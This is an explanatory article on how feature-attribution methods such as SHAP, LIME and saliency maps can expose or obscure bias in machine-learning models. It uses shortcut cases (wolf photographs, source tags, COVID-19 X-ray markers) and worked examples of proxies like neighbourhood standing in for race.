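# Feature attributions and biased models: when explanations make bias look reasonable

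## How feature attributions work and what they could reveal about bias

A feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. The parts might be the fields of a loan application, the words of an email or the pixels of an X-ray. Attributions are a type of post-hoc explanation, which is computed after training and doesn't change how the model works. They became popular because many accurate models, such as deep neural networks, are too complicated to understand directly.

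When a model relies on a stereotype or an accident of its data, a feature attribution might expose this, or it might make the decision look reasonable. A common argument for attributions is that they reveal bias. By this argument, if a model that screens loan applicants relies on gender, gender will get a high score, and a loan officer will see it and step in. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists fairness among the benefits of such methods because they can help uncover bias and thus ensure fair decisions. But the officer might instead see a list headed by income and years in work, find it sensible, and accept a decision that would otherwise have raised questions.

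"Bias" covers a couple of problems here. One is a spurious correlation, or shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task, like snow in the background of wolf photographs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) mentions a dataset in which the patient's ID number strongly predicted the outcome. A model that uses such a number can score very well and still be useless on new patients.

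The other problem involves protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race or gender that law or ethics forbids as a basis for certain decisions. Deleting the gender column doesn't solve the problem, because the data can still contain proxies, which are unprotected features that carry information about a protected attribute. Attendance at a women's college, for example, is a proxy for gender. A shortcut tends to become apparent eventually, when the model fails on new data, but a proxy can predict accurately for years and still be an illegitimate basis for a decision.

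### SHAP

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP, a family of attribution methods, on the Shapley value. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for a given input and its average output. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shapley values have become the de facto standard for tabular data.

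The method needs a way to talk about partial information. Let v(S) be the expected output when only the features in the set S are known. With S empty, v(S) is the average output over all applicants; with every feature in S, it is the model's actual output for this one. If F is the set of all features, the score for feature i is:

φ(i) = Σ over all S ⊆ F∖{i} of ( |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

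The last factor is the change in expected output when feature i is added to the features in S. The fraction in front is the probability that, if the features are added in random order, exactly those in S come before i. So the Shapley value is the average change in expected output from adding feature i, over every possible order.

Suppose a loan model uses two features, income and debt, to output the probability of approval, with v(none) = 0.5, v(income) = 0.7, v(debt) = 0.4 and v(both) = 0.7. The average covers only two orders, income first and debt first.

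| Order of arrival | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 |
| Debt, then income | 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 |
| Average | 0.25 | −0.05 |

Income gets 0.25 and debt gets −0.05, which sum to 0.2, the difference between the average applicant (0.5) and this one (0.7). Debt gets a negative score even though learning the debt changes nothing once the income is known, because the score is an average over hypothetical cases in which different features are known. It does not show what would happen if the applicant paid off the debt.

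Much of SHAP's appeal comes from Lundberg and Lee's proof that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values satisfy three reasonable conditions. The scores must add up to the output, a missing feature must get zero, and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before with every combination of other features, its score must not fall.

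The proof takes v(S) as given, but someone has to decide what "not knowing" a feature means. One option is to average over people who share the applicant's known values, and another is to fill in the unknown values from the whole population, regardless of the known ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that these options agree in general only when the features are independent, so correlated features can get different scores for the same model and person, depending on the method. They also give an example without data, in which a model multiplies two inputs that both equal 1. Each input gets half the credit when measured from a starting point of (0, 0), but the second gets all of it when measured from (1, 0). Neither answer is wrong, because they compare the inputs with different starting points. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution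 method relies on assumptions.

Calculating the values exactly requires v(S) for every subset of the features, and twenty features have over a million subsets. Software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample or uses the structure of particular models, such as decision trees.

### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, treats the model as a black box and fits a simple linear model to its behaviour near one input. The idea is that a complicated curve looks straight if you zoom in far enough.

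To explain how a classifier labelled an email, LIME makes thousands of variants by deleting words at random and runs the classifier on each one. It then fits a linear model that can use only a limited number of words, minimising the squared difference between the linear model's outputs and the classifier's, with more weight on variants closer to the original email. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. A positive coefficient means that the word's presence pushed the output towards the predicted class. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

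Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy figure could not have revealed this because the test messages had the same pattern. The result is good evidence that attributions can expose a shortcut, but this was an easy case because "Posting" is obviously not a sound reason to put a message in the atheism class.

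LIME has limitations that its inventors acknowledged. If the model's behaviour is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear approximation describes it well. The explanation can also use only the pieces that the variants switch on and off. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", where no single patch is responsible. LIME would presumably also miss a shortcut based on the overall brightness of a hospital's scans.

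LIME and SHAP are closely related. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values under one particular weighting of the variants. LIME usually uses a different weighting, so the two methods can disagree about the same decision. Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. An auditor who sees a worrying feature at the top of one method's list may well not find it at the top of another's.

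### Saliency maps

A saliency map, or heatmap, highlights the pixels or regions of an image that the output is most sensitive to. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivate it with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. In such a model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image. The weights of that function are the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. The map displays the size of the gradient at each pixel, so a tiny change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot.

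Raw gradient maps tend to look like static. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) smooths them by adding random noise to many copies of the image, computing a map for each copy and averaging the maps. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the network's last convolutional layer, which contains a stack of small grids. Each grid responds to some visual pattern and preserves roughly where in the image the pattern occurred. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the weighted grids together and keeps only the positive values. The result is a coarse heatmap, 14 by 14 cells in the original paper's networks, which software stretches over the image.

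These maps measure sensitivity, which is related to contribution but isn't the same thing. Smilkov and colleagues note that an important feature can saturate the score, so that a small change to the feature barely changes the score and the feature's gradient is close to zero.

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" had no ground truth to compare its maps against, so it judged them by eye, partly by whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. It acknowledged that the speckled maps may accurately describe what the network does. Judging maps by whether they highlight the object can mislead someone looking for bias. If a network recognises wolves by the snow, a correct heatmap should highlight the snow, but a test that favours highlights on the animal would give that map a lower score.

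### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard terms for this problem. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model's output depends on, and plausible if it looks sensible to a person, whether or not it is faithful. To illustrate the danger, they describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

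They also argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, and that users performing better with an explanation does not show that it is faithful. For example, a heatmap over text might highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had no connection to how the model reached its output.

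Researchers therefore test faithfulness on the model itself, either by deleting the features with the highest scores and checking that the output changes, or by keeping only those features and checking that it stays the same. But *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that existing measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A recent thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg advised giving up on perfect faithfulness and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. That seems right, but an auditor still needs to know how much is enough.

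A plausible explanation, such as a heatmap that highlights sensible places, may not be a useful sign that the model is sensible. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested something close to this by training image models with extra objectives, some of which constrain where the attributions fall. The objectives that most improved the plausibility of the explanations were not the ones that most reduced reliance on a planted shortcut. More plausible explanations did not imply less use of the shortcut, or vice versa.

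Stereotypes pose a more serious problem because many people find them plausible. Even when a perfectly faithful attribution shows that a model relies on a stereotype, readers can fail to see anything wrong.

### What must hold for an explanation to help

For an attribution to help with bias, three links must all hold:

- **Reporting:** the attribution must report what the model uses.
- **Recognition:** the person must recognise that use as illegitimate.
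- **Correction:** the person must then change the right decisions.

Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each from an image search engine. It did well on further images from the search engine but was only 82% accurate at test time. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The researchers then checked the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses and retrained the network, it reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set.

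It's a nice result, but the researchers had built the model, were looking for a fault and could retrain it. The heatmap also only highlighted a face. The researchers came up with gender as the explanation, which the errors and the counts then supported. Elsewhere in the same paper, Selvaraju and colleagues look at ordinary misclassified photographs and conclude that "seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations". They count this as a merit of the method, and it is one when the photographs really are ambiguous. When the model is biased, though, the risk is that an explanation makes a mistake look reasonable.

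Feature attributions can fail to reveal bias because the method is unfaithful to the model, or because it credits features correlated with a protected attribute instead of the attribute itself. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen draw on a distinction between a motivating reason, which actually moved an agent to act, and a normative reason, which would justify the act. They argue that post-hoc methods are supposed to provide motivating reasons but provide normative ones at most. People can also deliberately build explanations that conceal a model's bias, which is known as fairwashing, but most of the cases below involve no intent to deceive.

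Whether people recognise bias in an explanation depends on their sense of what counts as a good reason. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that people usually rely on intuition, without acknowledging it, to move from describing a model to judging it. Intuition is unreliable here because people value machine learning partly for finding relationships that defy intuition. They may reject a legitimate feature because it looks strange, or accept a familiar one that is standing in for race. Some unfairness is also visible only when explanations are compared. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. The model approves both, but it penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. Either explanation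 would look fine on its own.

Correcting bias is the step that advocates of explanations most often overlook. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) examined 175 articles and found seven typical claims about how explanations promote fairness, many of them vague about the mechanism. They distinguish observing an unfair property of a model from altering it, and a method can be good at the first without helping with the second. They also note that some kinds of unfairness can be seen without any explanation, by comparing rates of favourable decisions across groups.

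Finding out whether explanations lead to better decisions requires experiments with people, which are rare. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) gives the figure in its title. Such experiments also have to record whether each recommendation was right and whether the person followed it. A loan officer who follows a wrong recommendation is showing overreliance, and one who rejects it makes a corrective override. Rejecting a correct recommendation is a detrimental override. An explanation that only made officers more suspicious of the model would increase both kinds of override, and the detrimental ones would harm applicants whom the model had treated correctly.

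## Shortcuts that attributions exposed in wolf photographs and chest X-rays

The best evidence that attributions expose bad associations comes mostly from images. In several well-known cases, a model scored well on its test set, a heatmap highlighted something irrelevant, and researchers then confirmed that the model depended on it. Ribeiro and colleagues argued that attributions can expose these associations because people have knowledge of the subject that the model lacks. For example, someone who knows what a wolf is can reject snow as a reason to label an animal a wolf.

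### Wolves in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then fitted a simple linear classifier to features from one of Google's image networks. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

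The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of them correct. The classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

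That is a large change, though the test was fairly easy. Nearly half the students had spotted the snow without any explanation, probably because the two mistakes made it obvious. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without seeing explanations. Still, a second look seems unlikely to account for most of the jump from 12 to 25.

The same paper has a less famous result that is arguably better evidence, because it includes correcting the model. Ribeiro and colleagues took the newsgroup classifier that relied on words like "Posting", showed its explanations to crowd workers who were not machine-learning experts, and asked them which words to delete. They retrained the classifier without those words, showed the new explanations to more workers, and repeated this for three rounds. Accuracy on a separate set of web pages improved, and each final classifier took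 under 11 minutes of work. The workers never saw those web pages and only had to notice that some words had nothing to do with religion.

### A tag on the horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a shortcut that nobody had planted. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching his trainer's reactions. The researchers compared two image classifiers, a deep network and an older kind of model, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs. Both identified horses very accurately.

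The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the model's output score and passes it backwards through the layers. At each layer, the method divides each unit's share of the score among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions, until it has distributed the whole score over the pixels. The heatmap therefore shows how the score itself is divided, unlike a gradient map, which measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel.

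The deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider. The older model's heatmap highlighted the lower left corner of the photograph, which contained a tag naming the image's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. When the researchers cut out the tag, the older model's confidence in the label "horse" fell sharply, while the deep network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model's output changed from "car" to "horse".

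Finding the tag required someone to look at the right heatmaps, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed a way to search through thousands of them, called spectral relevance analysis:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same size and shape.
3. Group similar heatmaps using spectral clustering, which works from the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities.
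4. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues, which indicates that the heatmaps fall into distinct groups, and give those groups to a person to inspect.

For the older model, this produced four groups of horse photographs. The model relied on the horse and rider in one group, and on hurdles and other riding scenery in another. It relied on the source tag in the other two, one made up of portrait photographs and the other of landscape photographs.

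The analysis then revealed a shortcut in the deep network. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges. In aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, looking for exactly this sort of problem, but they didn't see it until software sorted the heatmaps into groups. A doctor who sees one heatmap per patient is in a worse position to notice such a shortcut.

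### COVID-19 detectors that read the markers

During 2020, researchers published many models that appeared to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) doubted these models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, because the developers had typically taken positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. They trained their own models in the same way, on 408 positive X-rays from scientific papers and websites and about 112,000 negative ones from a single American hospital. The models lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from Spain. Using simpler models did not help, nor did counting an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

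The researchers then used saliency maps to find out what the models were relying on. Some maps highlighted the lungs, as hoped, but they also frequently highlighted the markers that distinguish left from right and arrows drawn on the published images. Others highlighted the edges of the X-ray and the outline of the heart, which radiologists don't routinely use to look for COVID-19. These highlights probably reflected differences in how the patients were positioned.

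To check, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between positive and negative X-rays. This changed the models' predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. They also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa, and these networks often added or removed markers. The test on Spanish X-rays had already revealed that the models were unreliable, and the saliency maps narrowed down the reasons.

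Proponents of attributions can fairly reply that testing at a new hospital doesn't always expose a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray, and that this ability carries over between the two datasets. If men were more likely to be positive in both datasets, a model could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the external test. A saliency map may not catch this either, because signs of sex are spread over much of the chest.

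### When people judge whether a prediction is fair

Nobody defends using a source tag to classify an image as a horse, but people disagree more about the use of protected attributes. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) found this disagreement among 160 American crowd workers, who judged a model that predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend and used race as a feature. Half the workers saw a model trained on the raw data, and half saw one trained on data the researchers had processed to reduce racial bias. Each worker rated the fairness of six predictions on a scale from 1 to 7. Two of the six were for borderline defendants whose prediction in the raw-data model would flip if only their race were changed.

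Each worker saw one of four styles of explanation. The "influence" style, the closest to a feature attribution, gave each feature a string of plus or minus signs to show its weight. Unlike SHAP scores, these were the same for every defendant. The "sensitivity" style listed the changes that would flip the prediction, and might show that a defendant would have got a better prediction if he had been white. The other two gave statistics from the training data or described similar past cases.

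Workers rated the race-dependent predictions as less fair, and the sensitivity style made this difference significantly clearer than the influence style did. But it only did so for workers who objected to the use of race. About a third thought that using race was fair or were neutral about it, and being told that race had decided the outcome didn't lower their ratings. Among workers who already trusted machine learning, the influence style made the predictions seem even fairer. The ratings suggest that a plain statement about race exposes more than a list of weights that includes race, but the workers had nothing at stake, so their ratings don't show what a judge would do.

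### Identity words in hate-speech detection

In the most thorough recent study, *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested 16 variants of attribution methods on models that label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. They measured bias independently of the explanations. In each comment, they replaced the words that identified a group, such as a race or religion, with words for another group, and recorded how much the model's confidence in its original answer changed. A good attribution method should give the identity words large scores in comments where this change is large.

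Occlusion, which removes a word and measures the effect on the output, did this well. Gradient methods could also do well, depending on how the researchers combined the scores. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and a gradient method scores each number. Averaging the scores lets positive and negative ones cancel out. Taking their overall size (the L2 norm) avoids this and worked much better. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that uses LIME's regression approach, was weak.

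Wang and colleagues also ran a small human audit. Six annotators looked at 48 comments with several explanations each, and rated from 1 to 5 how much the model's prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The researchers then calculated how well these ratings correlated with the measured bias. The table compares these correlations with those of the attribution scores alone, for racial bias in two language models.

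| Method | Scores alone, BERT | Scores alone, Qwen3-4B | Human ratings | How interpretable annotators found it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring direction | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 2.9 |
| Attention weights | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Input × gradient, overall size | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| Input × gradient, average | 0.30 | 0.17 | −0.08 | 2.4 |

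The method that annotators found most interpretable was one of the least useful to them. The exact ranking isn't very reliable because it is based on only 48 comments. No one rated the comments without an explanation, so the audit can't show how much the explanations added. The annotators also knew that they were looking for racial bias. But the results for the scores alone are based on thousands of predictions and held up on a second dataset.

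Standard tests of faithfulness didn't predict which methods would detect bias. On BERT, the average version of input × gradient beat the overall-size version on faithfulness but tracked bias less well. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the faithfulness tests mask words from anywhere in the comment, while their measure of bias swaps one group for another.

Attributions worked better than asking a language model whether a prediction relied on stereotypes. Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 of 4,000 predictions, and swapping identities affected those less than the rest. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, did better. The predictions it flagged moved by an average of 4.4 percentage points when the identities were swapped, against 2.4 for the others. But the half of the predictions with the highest gradient scores moved by an average of 5.0 points, against 0.1 for the other half. Both language models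 are weak by 2026 standards, so a newer one might do as well as the gradient scores.

Attributions failed at choosing the fairest model from a set of candidates. The researchers ranked models by their average attribution to identity words on one set of comments, then checked the ranking against measured bias on another. No attribution method consistently matched the simpler approach of swapping the identity words in the first set and measuring the bias directly. For models like Qwen3-4B, that simpler approach ranked the candidates perfectly. Attributions also often took more compute. Wang and colleagues think that training and prompting techniques meant to reduce bias also change how a model's attributions behave, which makes scores hard to compare between models. When bias was measured as the gap in error rates between groups, neither approach predicted the ranking better than chance.

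They also left out models that reason step by step before answering, because the attributions went mostly to the model's own reasoning instead of the comment. This is a significant gap, since many models now work this way.

### What made these shortcuts findable

Heatmaps are well suited to shortcuts like snow, source tags and X-ray markers, which are visible, occupy a particular part of the image and are obviously irrelevant once someone points them out. They are much less suited to a property of the whole image, such as its sharpness or contrast. LIME has the same limitation with the sepia-toned photographs. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset of COVID-19 X-rays. The researchers found them by training networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. If a network trained to detect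 differences in sharpness can distinguish the positive X-rays from the negative ones, then sharpness is available as a shortcut.

In most of these cases, the investigators also had a good idea of what they would find. Ribeiro and colleagues had planted the snow. DeGrave and colleagues knew that the X-rays came from different sources. Wang and colleagues supplied a list of identity words, although cutting the gender list from 222 words per gender to a handful of pronouns made little difference. The source tag and the blue padding are the exceptions, and they show that attributions can reveal unsuspected shortcuts. But the specialists who found them had access to the model and a whole dataset of heatmaps, so their situation was very different from that of the users in the later bone-age X-ray tests who didn't know the shortcut.

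### Leads for further tests

Deck and colleagues accept that there is a case for using attributions where it's clear which features are legitimate, such as in computer vision. They object to extending this to fairness in general. A low attribution score for race or gender doesn't guarantee demographic parity, meaning equal rates of favourable decisions across groups, because the model can use proxies instead. Some of the papers they surveyed assume that it does.

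A high attribution score for a sensitive feature doesn't prove unfairness either. Deck and colleagues give the example of standardised tests used to predict success at college. Some students can afford coaching and retakes, so the same test score can mean different things in different groups, and a model that takes group membership into account might be fairer. An explanation that shows "gender" is therefore harder for a loan officer to judge than one that shows snow is for a student.

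Deck and colleagues report the view that fairness audits don't need explanations. The model-selection result from Wang and colleagues supports this view, at least when the auditor can measure the bias directly. But an audit of outcomes alone would miss the unequal reasoning behind the two loan approvals that Popoola and Sheppard imagine.

Proponents' best answer is that attributions produce hypotheses, which researchers then test on the model. Joseph Janizek, who worked on the COVID-19 study, made a similar point in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, calling for "a better ecosystem of methods" that connect with each other. In the good cases, researchers used attributions to decide what to test. Pasting a tag onto an image of a Ferrari is much more convincing than a heatmap with a bright corner, but nobody would have thought to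 try it without the heatmap.

This defence seems right for developers and auditors, who can edit an input and run the model again. It is much weaker for a radiologist with one heatmap or a loan officer with one list of features, who usually can't run such tests. It also depends on the attribution looking odd enough to prompt a test. If a model relies on something that looks like a sensible reason, people may see nothing to test.

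## An income model with a racial gap and almost no attribution to race

In *FairLint-DL*, Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026) audited a model that predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The model was trained on the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark with 32,561 records from 1994 US census data. Education, age and marital status ranked highest by SHAP importance, and all three look like sensible reasons to predict a high income. Years of education had an average importance of 0.891, compared with 0.010 for race. Yet the model predicted a high income for one racial group only a little more than half as often as for the other (a demographic parity ratio of 0.564).

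These importances are in log-odds. Starting from a probability of 50%, a shift of 0.891 raises it to about 71%, and a shift of 0.010 raises it by a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who read only the list would reasonably conclude that race made almost no difference. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari suggest that race affects the predictions through features correlated with it. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the two numbers and didn't test it by, for example, working out which features act as proxies.

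FairLint-DL trains its own small neural network on whatever dataset a developer gives it. No bank or employer used this model, and one in real use might behave differently. The fairness figures come from 500 people, and the tool combined five racial categories into two groups, which Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari acknowledge is a poor fit for attributes with more than two values.

The ratio of 0.564 doesn't prove that the model is at fault, either. If fewer people in one group really earned over $50,000 in 1994, a perfect predictor would also predict high incomes for fewer of them. For this reason, Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, consider demographic parity rarely appropriate for predictive models. Whether the gap is a problem depends largely on how the predictions are used. A statistician estimating incomes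 wants the predictions to match the real gap, but a lender who sets credit limits by predicted income reproduces that gap in the limits.

The audit also classes 96% of the 500 predictions as discriminatory. This could be consistent with the tiny score for race, because the measure varies age, race, sex and native country together, and age could account for much of the result. The measure is also questionable, because as the paper defines it, a model that gave someone a 50% chance of a high income whatever their age, race, sex and country would still get the maximum score for discrimination.

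### A neighbourhood that stands in for race

A model can have a large racial gap even when race receives almost no attribution. Suppose a lender's model has two inputs, a neighbourhood indicator, z, and race, r, each coded as 0 or 1. Half the population has z = 1, and r agrees with z for 90% of people. The model outputs z, where 1 means approval, so race has no direct effect on the output.

Recall that SHAP works from v(S), the expected output when only the features in S are known, and that there are two ways to treat the unknown ones. Marginal SHAP fills them in from the whole population:

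v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Conditional SHAP averages only over people who share the known values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Here x_S stands for the applicant's known values and X for a randomly chosen person. For an applicant with z = 1 and r = 1, the two versions differ only in the result they give when only race is known.

| | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| v(nothing known) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
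| v(z) | 1 | 1 |
| v(r) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| v(z and r) | 1 | 1 |
| Score for neighbourhood | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Score for race | 0 | 0.2 |

In the marginal version, learning the applicant's race never changes the expected output, so race gets an attribution of 0. In the conditional version, 90% of people with r = 1 live in the favoured neighbourhood, so learning race first raises the expected output by 0.4, and learning the neighbourhood then adds 0.1. If the neighbourhood is learned first, it adds 0.5 and race adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives 0.3 for neighbourhood and 0.2 for race.

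The model approves 90% of one racial group and 10% of the other. This gap of 0.8 is the same whichever version of SHAP the lender runs.

The marginal score for race is 0 however large the gap is. If race agreed with the neighbourhood only half the time, there would be no gap. If they always agreed, the model would approve everyone in one group and nobody in the other, but race would still score 0.

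Conditional SHAP does better here, since its score for race grows with the gap. But the score also depends on which other columns are in the data. Suppose there is a duplicate of z that the model ignores. Race now gets credit only if it comes before both columns, which happens in a third of the orders, so its score falls from 0.2 to 0.13. If nine columns carry the same information about the neighbourhood, race gets 0.04. The model and its decisions are unchanged in both cases. Real datasets contain many overlapping columns, so conditional SHAP might well have given race a low score in the income model too.

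Even a conditional score of exactly 0 doesn't guarantee equal outcomes. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives an example in which the output depends on a single input, equally likely to be 1 or −1 in one group and 2 or −2 in the other. The average is 0 in both groups, so learning someone's group doesn't change the expected output, and group membership gets a score of 0. But a lender who approved everyone above 1.5 would approve half of the second group and nobody in the first. The same paper proves that a score of 0 does guarantee equal treatment if the model is linear and the features are independent. But independent features can't include proxies, so the guarantee doesn't cover the models that auditors most need to check.

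FairLint-DL uses KernelSHAP from the standard SHAP software. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) say in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that this method calculates marginal values, which most people use in practice because they are much easier to estimate. So the 0.010 means that the network's output barely depends on the race column itself, which is compatible with a racial gap of any size.

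Mortgage data suggest how much of a real racial gap can come through features other than race. In *Decomposing Discrimination*, Rajamanickam (2026) analysed 89,465 applications from New York State in 2022 and found a racial gap of 7.9 percentage points in denial rates. Using a causal analysis, Rajamanickam attributed about 23% of the gap to race directly and the other 77% to financial features that race affects, such as the debt-to-income ratio, and described this larger part as invisible to SHAP. The causal split depends on strong assumptions. If lenders had information that the data lack, and it differed by race, the analysis would count its effect as direct discrimination. Whatever the right split is, a marginal SHAP score for race would leave out the part that comes through the financial features.

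### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued for years about which version of SHAP is correct. Some object that conditional SHAP credits features the model doesn't use, like race in the neighbourhood example. Others object that marginal SHAP mixes values from different people, and so evaluates the model on combinations that never occur, such as a teenager with 30 years of work experience.

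In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), including both of SHAP's inventors, argue that the two versions explain different things. Marginal values, which they call "interventional", are true to the model because they credit only the features that affect its output. Conditional values, which they call "observational", are true to the data because they spread credit over features that carry the same information.

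To illustrate the difference, they trained a simple model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by each version of SHAP. They then replaced the top features one at a time with the average applicant's values and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the marginal ranking, since changing a feature that the model doesn't use has no effect on the prediction. An applicant who wants to know what to change should therefore see marginal values.

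Their second example favours conditional values. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, trained a sparse linear model to predict it, and used SHAP to look for the 40. The model had picked some genes from correlated groups and ignored others. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the true genes. That makes it more useful to a biologist looking for causes, who cares about the data rather than which genes one model happened to pick.

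An auditor looking for proxies seems closer to the biologist. Chen and colleagues also trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional SHAP gave credit to body mass index, which the model did not use, because it is correlated with the features that the model did use. They suggest that conditional values could similarly detect bias when a model depends on a sensitive feature that its developers deliberately excluded. They add that simpler methods, such as looking at correlations, can also find proxies. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses almost the same example as the neighbourhood one to argue that conditional values are misleading. They are misleading as a description of the model, but the 0.2 is the only hint in either list that neighbourhood may be standing in for race.

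Still, neither number measures discrimination. If z recorded whether the applicant repaid their last loan instead of where they live, the gap and every figure in the table would be the same, but most people would judge the model very differently. So the scores can't show whether z is a legitimate reason.

Attributions that are true to the model are also a weak basis for judging fairness when a proxy is very good. Suppose that race and neighbourhood agree for everyone. A model that outputs neighbourhood and a model that outputs race then make the same decision about every real person, but marginal SHAP gives race 0 in the first model and 0.5 in the second. The difference comes from how the models would treat people whose race and neighbourhood disagree, and no such people exist. That might matter if the population changes, but it is a strange reason to call one model fair and the other racist.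 Conditional SHAP gives race and neighbourhood 0.25 each in both models.

### Correlated features in boosted trees

A developer could easily have ended up with a slightly different model, and correlated features can then swap places in the list. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) studied this in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*. Gradient boosting, a popular method for tables of data, builds a model from a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by those before it.

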